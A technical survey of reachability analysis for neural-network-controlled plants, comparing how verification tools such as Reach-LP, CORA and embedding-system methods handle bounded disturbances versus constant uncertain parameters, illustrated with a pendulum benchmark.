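# Bounded disturbances and uncertain plant parameters in reachability analysis of neural network controllers

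## The closed loop, its reachable set and two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network controller takes the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, as input and returns a command for the machine's motors or control surfaces. Engineers train one by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour over many trials, or by having it imitate an existing controller. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, list road vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance, robots and heating systems among the applications. They also point out that simulation cannot establish safety, because it checks only a sample of starting states. Reachability analysis covers all the starting states at once by computing a set that contains every state the machine can get into. It then compares that set with the states the machine must avoid or reach.

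The computation starts from equations of motion, which are never exact. Wind may push on a drone, a robot arm may pick up a load of unknown weight, or a bearing may have more friction than specified in its data sheet. A verification tool can account for these unknown quantities by letting them range over bounded sets, so that a proof holds for every value in those sets.

### The model

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state x, a list of numbers, changes at the rate

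x' = f(x, u, w, p)

where u is the command, w a disturbance from outside and p the list of physical coefficients, such as masses and friction constants. Many papers write only w. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, for example, let one symbol stand for outside disturbances and for errors in the model alike. Separate letters make it easier to see what each kind of unknown does.

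The controller is a function u = N(x). In a feed-forward network, the usual type here, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which is max(0, y), or tanh. Since the controller runs on a digital computer, it evaluates N only at the sampling times 0, Δt, 2Δt and so on, and holds the command in between:

u(t) = N(x(kΔt)) for kΔt ≤ t < (k+1)Δt.

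*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) calls this arrangement by its engineering name, zero-order hold. The plant and the controller, each acting on the other, form the closed loop.

A pendulum from the yearly competition for verification tools will serve as the example throughout. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it as a weightless beam of length L with a ball of mass m at its end, standing upside down and driven by a torque T. With θ for the angle from upright and c for the friction coefficient, the equation of motion is

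θ'' = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ') / (mL²).

The benchmark is a test problem in artificial units, with m = 0.5, L = 0.5, c = 0 and g = 1, which give θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T. Gravity pulls the ball away from upright, and the controller applies a new torque every 0.05 seconds to push it back. The pendulum may start at any angle from 1.0 to 1.175 radians with any angular velocity from 0 to 0.2. θ must stay between 0 and 1 from t = 0.5 to t = 1, so a pendulum that starts outside this range has ten control periods to enter it.

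The hold between samples can affect whether the loop meets its requirement. Three of the four competing tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) proved the requirement for the sampled controller, each in under five seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous-time controllers, and the same network fails the requirement under continuous feedback. Sasaki and colleagues show a run from the upper corner of the initial set that is still outside the permitted range at t = 0.5. A proof for one version of the loop therefore does not carry over to the other, even with the same network and plant.

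### What "verified" and "unknown" mean

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in at time t, given any starting state in the initial set X₀, any disturbance with values in the set W and any parameters in the set P. Jafarpour and colleagues state the usual task as a target-avoid problem, in which R(T) must lie inside a goal set at the final time T and R(t) must not intersect an unsafe set at any earlier time.

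No general method computes R(t) exactly. Wang and colleagues note that reachability of a given state is undecidable for nonlinear plants, meaning that no algorithm can determine it in every case. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains R(t) and is usually larger. Most of them work through the control periods one at a time, which takes twenty rounds for the pendulum. In each round, the tool encloses all commands the network can give for the current set of states, then all motions of the plant during one period under those commands. The enclosure at the end of the period is the starting set for the next round.

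The guarantee is proved by induction, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) write out for a discrete-time plant in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first computed set equals X₀. If the computed set at step k contains the true set, then its image under the dynamics contains the true set at step k+1, and so does the next computed set, which encloses that image. The excess from each step carries into the next, so the sets tend to grow.

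If the computed sets meet the requirement, the true sets do too, and the tool reports "verified". This result holds only for the f, N, X₀, W and P given to the tool, so it does not cover disturbances outside W.

If the computed sets overlap the unsafe region, the tool can report only "unknown". Xie and Alanwar say this answer carries no information, because both an unsafe system and a safe system with a loose enclosure can produce it. For the competition's quadrotor, a model with twelve state variables, JuliaReach returned "unknown" although simulations looked correct. It could prove the requirement only after the initial ranges were shrunk from ±0.4 to ±0.004. CORA verified the full ranges in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach verified them after cutting the initial set into 1,024 pieces and computing for almost an hour. The drone and its network were the same in all three cases, so the "unknown"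 came from JuliaReach's imprecision. For the competition's spacecraft docking problem, by contrast, no tool has found a proof for the full initial set or a counterexample.

A third answer, "falsified", needs one run that violates the requirement. CORA searches for such a run by random simulation and then encloses it rigorously, because ordinary simulation has numerical error. When the model has uncertain parameters and disturbances, a counterexample must specify the parameter values and the disturbance over time, as well as the starting state.

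### Disturbance and parameter

The pendulum benchmark contains no unknowns beyond its starting state. Adding an outside torque w, from a draught or a tugging cable, gives

θ'' = (g/L) sin θ + (T + w − cθ') / (mL²).

The additive disturbance w is an unknown term added to the dynamics. Uncertainty in m or c is parametric, meaning that the plant coefficient is known only to lie in a set. Each row of the table has one unknown and uses the benchmark's values for everything else.

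| Unknown | Its place in θ'' | When it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| outside torque w | adds 8w | only when w = 0 |
| friction c | adds −8cθ' | when the pendulum is at rest |
| mass m | turns 8T into 4T/m | when the controller applies no torque |

The ranges here are invented to illustrate the sizes of these effects. An outside torque of up to 0.01 in either direction shifts the angular acceleration by up to 0.08, regardless of the pendulum's state. A friction coefficient between 0 and 0.1 contributes at most 0.8 times the angular velocity, always against the motion. If the mass is known to within ten per cent, from 0.45 to 0.55, the factor in front of T lies between about 7.3 and 8.9 instead of being exactly 8. This range is asymmetric about 8 because m is in the denominator. The resulting error is proportional to T, so it is largest when the controller applies the most torque. The gravity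 term is unaffected, because the ball's weight and its resistance to turning both grow in proportion to its mass. When several quantities are uncertain together, their effects multiply, because m divides the friction and the outside torque as well as T.

How an unknown behaves over time is a separate matter from where it stands in the equation. A modeller can make one of three assumptions about either w or p:

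- It is constant. The tool does not know the value, but the value never changes during a run. A ball that somebody weighed badly fits this description.
- It varies slowly. The value may drift within its set, but no faster than some rate r, so that |p'(t)| ≤ r. Friction in a warming bearing is an example.
- It is free to change at any moment, and may take any value in its set independently of earlier values. Gusts are the standard case, and a quantity of this sort is a time-varying unknown.

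A disturbance can be constant, like the torque from a steady wind, and a plant parameter can change over time, like the effective mass of a half-full tank as the liquid sloshes.

Most published definitions let the disturbance vary freely over time. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022), whose method is part of CORA, defines the reachable set over all disturbances whose value lies in W at each moment. Jafarpour and colleagues also allow every piecewise continuous signal in W. For linear plants in discrete time, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) adds a noise term that takes a new value at each step from an interval with known ends. Handling a constant unknown p requires only a small extension of the model, in which p becomes another state variable with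 p' = 0 and an uncertain starting value. Kochdumper and colleagues treat the command u the same way, as it is constant within a control period.

The choice between constant, slowly varying and free disturbances is easy to overlook. Among the competition's twelve benchmarks, only the unicycle (a simple car model) has an explicit disturbance term in its equations, an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. The benchmark describes this error only as bounded. JuliaReach models it as a constant with an uncertain starting value, so its "verified" result covers only constant errors. Every constant signal is also slowly varying, and every slowly varying signal is also allowed under the free assumption, so a proof under the free assumption holds under the other two, but a proof for constant signals guarantees nothing about the rest. Under any of the three assumptions, the analyst still needs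 a set W or P and has to justify its size.

### Shapes for sets, lines for networks

A computer cannot store an arbitrary set, so each tool commits itself to a family of shapes.

The simplest is the interval box, which has one lower and one upper limit per variable. The pendulum's initial set is a box, in this case a rectangle in the plane of angle and angular velocity with sides parallel to the axes. Boxes require little computation, but they cannot represent two variables rising and falling together.

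A zonotope is the set of all points c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, where c is its centre, g₁, g₂, … are vectors, and each factor β is between −1 and 1. It is always convex, and its sides need not be parallel to the coordinate axes. In the plane it looks like a stretched hexagon or octagon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long.

A polynomial zonotope may bend, into a banana for instance, because its formula also allows powers and products of the factors. Kochdumper and colleagues give an example in the plane whose points have the coordinates

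(4 + 2α₁ + α₂ + 2α₁³α₂ + β₁, 4 + 2α₂ + 2α₁³α₂)

with α₁, α₂ and β₁ each between −1 and 1. The factors α₁ and α₂ appear in both coordinates and so tie them together. The factor β₁ appears in one place only and merely thickens the shape.

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval for the error, p(x) + [a, b], chosen so that the true function's value at each x lies within these bounds. For the pendulum, p could give the angle at time t as a polynomial in the starting angle and velocity. Such a model shows how far the states spread and also where each starting state leads. Wang and colleagues regard the latter as its main advantage over shapes that describe only the range.

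Published comparisons disagree about which shape works best. Kochdumper and colleagues enclosed the outputs of small random networks and got tighter sets from polynomial zonotopes than from Taylor models, whose error intervals grew quickly. A year later, Wang and colleagues compared their own Taylor-model tool with six others, including CORA, and reported that theirs produced the tightest sets in the shortest time. Each group found its own method best, so neither result is strong evidence for a ranking.

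The network itself needs an enclosure as well, and many tools get it from CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed for image classifiers. CROWN traps each activation function between two straight lines. If the input y of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3, for example, then max(0, y) never rises above the line 0.75(y + 1) and never falls below the line 0. To bound the network's output from above, CROWN starts at the last layer and replaces each neuron by its upper line where its weight is positive and by its lower line where the weight is negative. The result is linear in the layer before, and the procedure repeats back to the input. At the end two linear functions enclose the whole network:

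Φx + β ≤ N(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in the given set.

For the pendulum, these are two tilted planes over the rectangle of states, and the torque lies between them. A linear function on a box takes its extremes at corners, so the highest corner of the upper plane and the lowest corner of the lower plane bound the torque.

Everett and colleagues object that a tool that keeps only those two extreme numbers applies both at every state, which the real controller would hardly ever do. Jafarpour and colleagues compare this to treating the controller as an adversary. The resulting bounds are too wide even for a stand-in controller as simple as T = −0.5θ. Over the pendulum's starting angles, the torque runs from −0.5875 to −0.5. Pairing every angle with every torque in that range puts the angular acceleration between −3.02 and −2.15. Using only the torque that belongs to each angle narrows this to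 between −2.85 and −2.32, so the first interval is 60 per cent wider than it needs to be.

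## First view: treat every unknown as a bounded disturbance

An analyst can gather everything that the equations of motion leave out into one disturbance w, choose a bounded set W for it, and look for a proof that holds whatever w does inside W. The case for doing so rests on a definition. Take a real run of the machine, and at each moment let w(t) be the actual rate of change of the state minus the rate that the model f gives. The machine then satisfies

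x' = f(x, u) + w(t)

exactly, since w is by definition whatever is missing. If w(t) stays in W for the whole run, the run is one of those that the proof covers.

This argument holds whether w depends on the state, the command, the weather or what happened ten seconds earlier. The proof therefore also covers errors that nobody has identified, such as a joint that bends although the model treats it as rigid, or play in a gearbox. A model with uncertain coefficients covers only errors that look like a wrong coefficient. The analyst does not need probabilities either. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) allows noise from an unknown distribution and uses only the two ends of its range.

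### One step of the computation

The method is simplest in discrete time. Everett and colleagues work with the linear model

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c + ω_t,

where the analyst knows A, B and c, and the disturbance ω_t lies in W. Starting from a set X_t that contains all current states, the tool bounds the commands that the network can give on X_t, pushes the states and their commands through the plant, and then adds W. Adding two sets means forming their Minkowski sum,

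S ⊕ W = { s + ω : s in S, ω in W }.

This addition is exact because ω_t can take any value in W regardless of the state. The over-approximation comes from the bounds on the network and the shape the tool uses to store the result.

Suppose the pendulum has the stand-in controller T = −0.5θ, and the tool uses Euler's rule, which keeps the rates of change fixed during each control period. After the first 0.05 seconds, the angles lie between 1.0 and 1.185 radians, and the angular velocities between −0.143 and 0.084 radians per second. An outside torque of at most 0.01 changes the velocity by up to 0.004 in that time, which widens the velocity range to between −0.147 and 0.088. Adding two boxes only requires adding their lower limits and adding their upper limits. A box needs two numbers per variable, no matter how many steps the tool has computed.

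To add two zonotopes, the tool adds their centres and puts their generators (the vectors g₁, g₂, … in the formula) into one list. This is also exact, but the list gets longer at every step. If each control period adds one generator for the outside torque and one for the error in the network's bounds, the pendulum's two starting generators become 42 after twenty periods. Tools shorten the list by order reduction, which replaces some generators, usually short ones, with a box around their sum. The box is larger than the set it replaces. For example, the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) span a diamond of area 8, and the smallest box around it is a square of area 16.

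A support function describes a convex set by how far it extends in each direction ℓ:

ρ_S(ℓ) = the largest value of ℓ·x for x in S.

The support function of S ⊕ W is ρ_S(ℓ) + ρ_W(ℓ), so computing it takes one addition per direction. For a linear plant without a controller, a tool can therefore compute the extent of the set after k steps directly, by adding one term for the initial set and k terms for the disturbances, without storing or reducing any sets. This doesn't work with a network in the loop, because linear bounds on the network hold only over a given set of states, and the tool has to construct such a set at every step.

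### Disturbances that change between samples

In continuous time the command stays fixed for a whole control period while the disturbance goes on changing. For the pendulum, one period of an outside torque w(s) shifts the velocity by the integral of 8w(s), and the angle by the integral of 8w(s) weighted by the time left in the period. (This leaves out gravity's response to the shift, which is tiny over 0.05 seconds.)

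A constant torque of magnitude at most 0.01 can move the pair (angle, velocity) only along a line segment, from (−0.0001, −0.004) to (0.0001, 0.004). A torque that reverses direction halfway through the period leaves the velocity unchanged but still shifts the angle by 0.00005. The set of all shifts that a varying torque can produce is a thin lens around the segment. The segment and the lens have the same smallest enclosing box, so over a single period a tool that uses boxes computes the same bounds whether the torque is constant or varies. A zonotope needs at least one more generator to cover the lens than to cover the segment.

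Analysts who use a discrete-time tool have to do this calculation themselves. If they choose the line segment as W, the proof does not cover a gust that reverses between two samples. A discrete-time result also covers only the states at the sampling times, so the plant may still enter the unsafe set between them.

### Linear bounds with process noise

Everett, Habibi and How call their method Reach-LP, for linear programming. (Process noise is their name for the disturbance ω.) One step goes as follows:

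1. CROWN encloses the network on X_t between two linear functions.
2. The tool picks a direction a, for instance the one that measures velocity. The next state extends in that direction by a·Ax + (a·B)u + a·c + a·ω. Where a command has a positive coefficient in a·B, the tool replaces it by its upper linear function, and elsewhere by its lower one.
3. What remains is linear in x. The tool finds its maximum over X_t with a linear program or, if X_t is a box, with a formula: the value at the centre plus each coefficient's absolute size times the half-width of the box.
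4. The tool adds the largest possible a·ω, taking the upper end of each noise range where a is positive and the lower end where a is negative.

The opposite direction gives the lower limit, and the limits for all chosen directions together enclose the next set. (In the journal version, the printed formula for item 4 chooses the ends by the sign of a·B. This looks like a misprint, since a·B has one entry per command and ω has one per state.)

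The gain comes from item 2. Suppose a velocity v between −0.2 and 0.2 obeys v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t + ω_t, where the noise ω_t is at most 0.01 in size and the network's command u_t is within 0.05 of −0.5v_t. Reach-LP maximises v − 0.5v + 0.05 + 0.01 and gets an upper bound of 0.16 on the next velocity. A tool that bounds the network separately adds the largest velocity, 0.2, the largest command, 0.15, and the same 0.01 of noise, and gets 0.36.

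The main competing method in 2021 was Reach-SDP, which Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues had published a year earlier. It describes neurons by quadratic relations, such as z(z − y) = 0 for a ReLU output z = max(0, y). It then searches for the tightest bound by semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices without negative eigenvalues). The quadratic relations keep more information about the network than pairs of lines do, but the computation takes much longer. Everett and colleagues compared the methods on a double integrator (a position and a velocity, with the command as acceleration) controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled runs, minus one.

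| Method | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, network bounded separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 pieces | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |

With the initial set unsplit, Reach-SDP's bounds were almost eight times tighter than Reach-LP's, but Reach-LP was about 2,500 times faster (the paper's caption gives 4,000, which does not match its own numbers). Splitting the initial set into 16 pieces made Reach-LP tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP in a small fraction of the time. With the same 16 pieces, Reach-SDP was again tighter but took eleven minutes. The speed difference grows with network depth, and with ten hidden layers Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds while Reach-LP needed less than 0.75.

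The Reach-SDP figures come from the competitors' reimplementation, and the conference version reports a different advantage, with bounds ten times tighter in half the time. The ranking by speed is almost certainly right, but the exact factors are unreliable.

This comparison also contains no noise, which is a more important limitation for studying disturbances. Everett and colleagues state that Reach-LP guarantees its bounds under the worst noise and that Reach-SDP does not, so they had no noisy result to compare with. They test Reach-LP with noise on a quadrotor model with six state variables, with sensor noise and a disturbance of up to 0.005 in each state equation. Computing the bounds for twelve steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds. The disturbance is small, because if it acts on the rates of change, as in the printed equation, it can directly change a velocity by at most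 0.006 over the whole flight.

Splitting the initial set helps less with disturbances than a reader might infer from the table. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds on the network, but all of W still acts on each piece at every step.

Reach-LP also assumes that A and B are known exactly. It leaves uncertainty in these matrices to future work, along with continuous time, which it approximates by Euler's rule. The guarantee therefore applies only to the discretised plant, unless W also covers the discretisation error.

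### One trajectory that encloses all the others

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) presents a different method, which works directly in continuous time and with nonlinear plants. The method tracks the lower and upper corners of a box as the box moves. For a plant with n state variables, the corners follow a set of 2n equations called the embedding system. Each face of the box moves outward at the fastest rate, or inward at the slowest, that the plant could have at any point on that face under any disturbance in W.

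No run can leave such a box. To cross the upper velocity face, the pendulum would have to reach that face and then increase its velocity faster than the face moves, but the face moves at the highest rate possible there. The formal proof treats a run as a box of zero size and shows that the embedding system preserves containment, which means that if one box contains another at the start, it still does later. One solution of the 2n equations therefore encloses the runs for every piecewise continuous disturbance signal in W, and the tool does not need to search over signals.

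The pendulum's embedding system fits on four lines. Write v for the angular velocity, a minus subscript for lower limits and a plus subscript for upper ones, and let the outside torque reach 0.01 in either direction. As long as the angles stay between 0 and π/2, where the sine increases,

θ₋' = v₋
v₋' = 2 sin θ₋ + 8T₋ − 0.08
θ₊' = v₊
v₊' = 2 sin θ₊ + 8T₊ + 0.08.

With the stand-in controller, the initial torque lies between −0.5875 and −0.5. The gap between v₋ and v₊ then grows at 1.02 radians per second squared, of which 0.70 comes from the torque range, 0.16 from gravity and 0.16 from the disturbance. The loose treatment of the controller contributes more than four times as much to this growth as the disturbance does.

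For more complicated plants, finding the extreme rate on each face is itself an optimisation problem. The method avoids solving it by using a decomposition function, a formula that bounds the rates using the box's lower and upper limits. The method has three versions, which differ in how they include the network in this function. The "global" version uses the network's range over the whole box. The "local" version runs CROWN again for every face, 2n times per integration step. The "hybrid" version runs CROWN once and evaluates the resulting linear functions on each face. For ReLU networks, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the local box lies inside the hybrid box, which lies inside the global one. On a vehicle model with four state variables, the hybrid version was nearly as tight as the local one and about as fast as the global one.

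In a longer follow-up paper, Jafarpour and colleagues show with a two-variable example why the treatment of the controller matters so much. The plant is

x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂
x₂' = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂, and the task is to find a box around the origin that no run can leave. The plant is stable even without the controller, which only speeds it up. Yet if the analysis keeps only the controller's range over the whole box, no box of any size passes the test, because a harmful command that belongs to the opposite side of the box could push the state out.

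The example has no disturbance, but we can add one of size at most d to the second equation. The range over the whole box still gives no bound. Bounds on each face prove that x₂ can stay within ±d/3, and substituting the controller's formula into the plant equation tightens this to ±d/4. The follow-up paper automates this substitution approach for networks. It combines CROWN's linear functions with bounds on the plant's derivatives, so the calculation keeps the controller's correcting effect. The paper tests the method on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

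For linear plants, Jafarpour and colleagues show that one version of their embedding, integrated by Euler's rule with small enough steps, gives the same boxes as Reach-LP on the discretised plant. On the quadrotor with no disturbance, the embedding took 0.047 seconds with Euler steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.170 seconds with a more accurate integration method. Reach-LP took 0.113 seconds on the same computer. The vehicle model includes a disturbance in its acceleration, but the paper gives no range for it. These experiments therefore show speed and tightness, but not how large a disturbance the loop can withstand.

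The guarantee has some gaps in practice. The theorem concerns the exact solution of the embedding system, but an ordinary numerical integrator returns an approximate one. The theorem also assumes that the network reacts continuously, so it does not cover a command held constant between sampling times. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) writes the embedding of the plant alone, with separate limits for state, command and disturbance. This version is valid for a held command if the command limits are fixed at each sampling time, as in the four pendulum equations, but it again treats the command range as independent of the state. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that even the best possible embedding can give a box that exceeds the reachable set by an amount proportional to the size of the initial set.

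### Turning an uncertain mass into a disturbance

A tool that accepts only an additive disturbance can still handle an uncertain parameter, if the analyst converts it first. For the pendulum's mass range of 0.45 to 0.55, the factor 4/m in front of the torque runs from 7.27 to 8.89 around the nominal 8. The analyst writes

(4/m)T = 8T + d, where d = (4/m − 8)T,

and looks for a bound on d. If the torque never exceeds 1 in either direction, d lies between −0.89 and 0.89 radians per second squared. The tool then works with the nominal plant, θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T + d, and a disturbance of that size. A better choice of nominal factor helps a little: with 8.08, the midpoint of the range, the bound falls to 0.81.

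The proof is valid for every mass in the range, but the converted model allows motions that no real pendulum can make. With no torque, a real pendulum balanced upright and at rest would stay there whatever its mass, but in the converted model its velocity can reach 0.044 radians per second after one control period. The bound is also too large when the controller does act. Holding the pendulum still at an angle of 1 radian takes a torque of 0.21, for which the true error is at most 0.19, less than a quarter of the 0.89 allowed in the model. An error of 0.89 is equivalent to an outside torque of 0.11, eleven times the draught assumed above.

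Bounding d also requires a bound on the torque T, which depends on the states the pendulum reaches, and those are what the tool is supposed to compute. If the motor cannot deliver a torque of more than 1, the analyst can use that actuator limit as the bound on T. Everett and colleagues build such limits into the network by appending two ReLU layers that clip its output.

Friction has no such limit. The term −8cθ' with c between 0 and 0.1 becomes −0.4θ' plus an error of at most 0.4 times the angular velocity, and the motor's specification doesn't limit how fast the pendulum swings. The analyst has to assume a range of velocities, compute the disturbance bound from it, run the tool and then check that the computed sets stay within that range, which would justify the assumption. Jafarpour and colleagues attach the same condition to their bounds on the network, which hold only while the box stays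 in the region for which CROWN computed them. If the sets leave the assumed velocity range, the analyst has to start again with a wider one. This brings a larger disturbance, which enlarges the sets again, so the analyst may never find a range that contains them.

Recomputing the bound in every control period avoids much of the overestimate. For the stand-in controller's torques in the first period, d lies between −0.52 and 0.43. The total contribution of the torque, 8T + d, then has a range of width 1.65, compared with 2.48 under the fixed bound of 0.89. The exact range of (4/m)T has width 1.59. Most of the overestimate in this example therefore comes from using one bound for the whole run rather than from the additive form.

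The embedding method does not need the conversion, since w can appear anywhere in its plant equation. The analyst can enter the mass as the disturbance, with W the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, and its effect is then zero when the torque is zero, as it should be. But the theorem covers every signal in W, so the proof must also hold for pendulums whose mass can change at any moment during the run.

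## Second view: keep unknown parameters as constants

The mass of a pendulum's ball and the length of a robot's forearm stay constant during a motion, even when their exact values are unknown. A tool that treats them as constants can rule out motions that would require them to change, and so compute smaller reachable sets.

Suppose the controller applies a torque of −0.5 to the pendulum for one control period and +0.5 for the next. Ignoring gravity, the velocity changes by −0.025 · 4/m and then by +0.025 · 4/m, so it returns to its starting value for any constant mass. If the mass may change at any moment, the tool has to allow for a mass of 0.45 during the first push and 0.55 during the second, or the reverse. The final velocity can then differ from the starting value by 0.04 radians per second in either direction. An outside torque of 0.01 can change the velocity by only a fifth as much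 over the same two periods.

Whether an unknown input is constant or varies over time can determine whether a property holds. Althoff, Bak and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, include a property of a building model that they assume to hold when the unknown input is constant and to fail when it varies freely. On that assumption, an analysis that lets the input vary cannot prove the property, however precise it is.

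### The parameter as an extra state

State augmentation, the device of carrying p as a state variable with p' = 0, turns the pendulum with uncertain mass into

θ' = v
v' = 2 sin θ + qT
q' = 0

where q stands for 4/m and starts anywhere between 7.27 and 8.89. (Using q instead of m spares the tool a division.) Any tool for nonlinear plants can handle this model without new code. Even a linear plant becomes nonlinear in the process, because its equations now multiply one state variable by another.

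The controller must not receive the new variable q as an input. If a tool feeds the whole state to the network, the analyst has to add a column of zero weights for q to the first layer. Otherwise the proof applies to a controller whose output can depend on the mass.

The augmented model is correct for every constant mass in the range, but it leads to smaller sets only if the set shape can record how the state depends on q. A box cannot do this because it does not store which velocity belongs to which mass. Its limits for q stay fixed, and its upper velocity face rises at the fastest rate that any q between them allows, which is the rate for q = 8.89 while the torque is positive and for q = 7.27 while it is negative. The resulting box is exactly as large as for a mass that varies freely, even though the model includes the equation q' = 0.

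### What the set has to remember

The expression p·x − p·x is zero for all p and x, so it makes a good test. If p lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x between 1 and 2, then p = 1 + 0.1α and x = 1.5 + 0.5β for some α and β between −1 and 1.

| Shape | How it stores p·x | Result for p·x − p·x |
|---|---|---|
| interval | 0.9 to 2.2 | −1.3 to 1.3 |
| zonotope | 1.5 + 0.15α + 0.5β + 0.05γ | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| polynomial zonotope or Taylor model | 1.5 + 0.15α + 0.5β + 0.05αβ | 0 |

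Interval arithmetic subtracts one range from the other as if the two products were independent. A zonotope cannot represent the term αβ, so the tool replaces it with a new factor γ in each product, and the two new factors do not cancel. The other terms do cancel, provided the tool tracks that α and β are the same in both products.

A zonotope is good enough for the two opposite pushes because each push applies the same torque in every state. With q = 8.08 + 0.81α, the first push changes the velocity by −0.202 − 0.020α and the second by 0.202 + 0.020α. Under feedback, the torque depends on the state, so the product qT contains terms that only the polynomial shapes can represent.

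Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, build Taylor models from polynomials in the initial conditions and time. An appended parameter is one more initial condition, so it also appears in the polynomial. The analyst can substitute a narrower mass range into the finished Taylor model and bound the resulting states without rerunning the tool, although the model's interval part stays as wide as before. When the tool returns "unknown", this helps to find the masses that cause that result.

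The approach is older than neural network controllers. Enszer (2008), in *Propagating Uncertainties in Modeling Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, poses the problem as y' = f(y, θ), where θ is a list of constants from a known set. Solvers of that period already used Taylor models to handle uncertain parameters and starting values together.

The extra variables make the polynomials longer. A degree-four polynomial in the pendulum's two state variables has up to 15 terms, and adding mass and friction raises the maximum to 70. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, three uncertain parameters raise it from 1,820 to 3,876. Tools therefore drop small terms and widen the interval to compensate, which loses some of the dependence on p.

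### Through the network

The network does not receive p as an input, but it receives states that depend on p, so its command depends on p too. How the tool bounds the network determines whether the analysis preserves this dependence.

Take a plant whose velocity obeys v_{t+1} = v_t + p·u_t, with the gain p = 1 + 0.1α constant but unknown. Suppose that after some steps the velocity is v = 0.2α, so that its entire spread comes from the unknown gain, and that the network's command stays within 0.05 of −0.5v. Linear bounds of the CROWN type then give

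u = −0.1α + 0.05β,

where the new factor β covers the gap between the upper and lower bound. Substituting this into the plant equation gives

v_{t+1} = 0.1α − 0.01α² + 0.05β + 0.005αβ,

which lies between −0.155 and 0.145. The coefficient of α has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, because the controller works against the error that the wrong gain has caused, and the formula contains that correction.

A tool that keeps only the network's output range bounds u between −0.15 and 0.15. It has to write u = 0.15γ with a factor γ unrelated to α, so the next velocity lies between −0.335 and 0.365. That range is more than twice as wide, even though the tool still treats p as constant and may have stored the plant's state as a polynomial. Evaluating the network by its output range even once loses the dependencies that the plant analysis has tracked.

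The competition tools differ on this point. As Sasaki and colleagues describe them, CROWN-Reach combines the Taylor models of the plant symbolically with CROWN's linear bounds, which is the substitution above. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant but zonotopes for the network, so the network step can carry forward only the linear part of the dependence. In all three, the gap between the network and its bounds adds new uncertainty, not linked to p, in every control period.

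### Conservative linearization

Much of the present tool support goes back to work in Munich on plants without neural networks. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, treated linear plants in which each matrix entry lies in an interval, and computed zonotopes for up to 100 state variables within seconds. The same three researchers extended the method to nonlinear plants a year later. For each time step, the method of Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, goes as follows:

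1. Replace the plant by its linear approximation near the centre of the current set. The uncertain parameters turn the entries of the matrices A and B into intervals.
2. Compute the reachable set of this linear plant for the time step.
3. Bound the linearization error over that set, using the second derivatives of f and the full parameter ranges.
4. If the error exceeds a preset limit, cut the current set in two and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise add the effect of the error, treated as a disturbance, to the set.

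One test of this approach used a row of water tanks, each draining into the next, with a conventional controller that sets the inflow from the level of the last tank. The drain coefficients lay between 0.0149 and 0.015. The uncertain coefficients raised the computing time from 18.1 to 26.3 seconds with six tanks, and from 704 to 796 seconds with thirty. The added time was modest, but the coefficient range was less than one per cent wide, so the test gives little evidence of how the approach would handle a mass known only to within ten per cent.

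Despite its title, this paper's problem statement lets each parameter vary over time within its interval instead of holding it constant. The paper requires the variation to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rate of change has some bound, but the method never uses a value for that bound. The computed sets are therefore valid however fast the parameters change, and they are no tighter when the parameters are constant.

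Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg developed an algorithm specifically for linear plants with constant parameters. Constant parameters make the mathematics easier because, without inputs, the state at time t is e^{A(p)t} times the starting state. If p varies over time, no single matrix exponential gives the state.

### What the tools offer

CORA has the most explicit support for constant parameters. Its *Manual* (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes for plants with uncertain parameters, one for linear plants and one for nonlinear plants. In both, an option sets whether the parameters are constant or time-varying. The default is constant, so a user who overlooks the option gets a result that does not cover parameters that drift over time.

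For linear plants, the format the user chooses for storing the uncertain matrices can also lose information. If the pendulum has a known friction of 0.1, its mass affects two matrix entries: q, which multiplies the torque, and −0.1q, which multiplies the velocity. An interval matrix stores a separate range for each entry, so it allows a light ball for the torque and a heavy one for the friction at the same time. A matrix zonotope, which is a central matrix plus multiples of other matrices, uses one factor for both entries, so they always correspond to the same mass.

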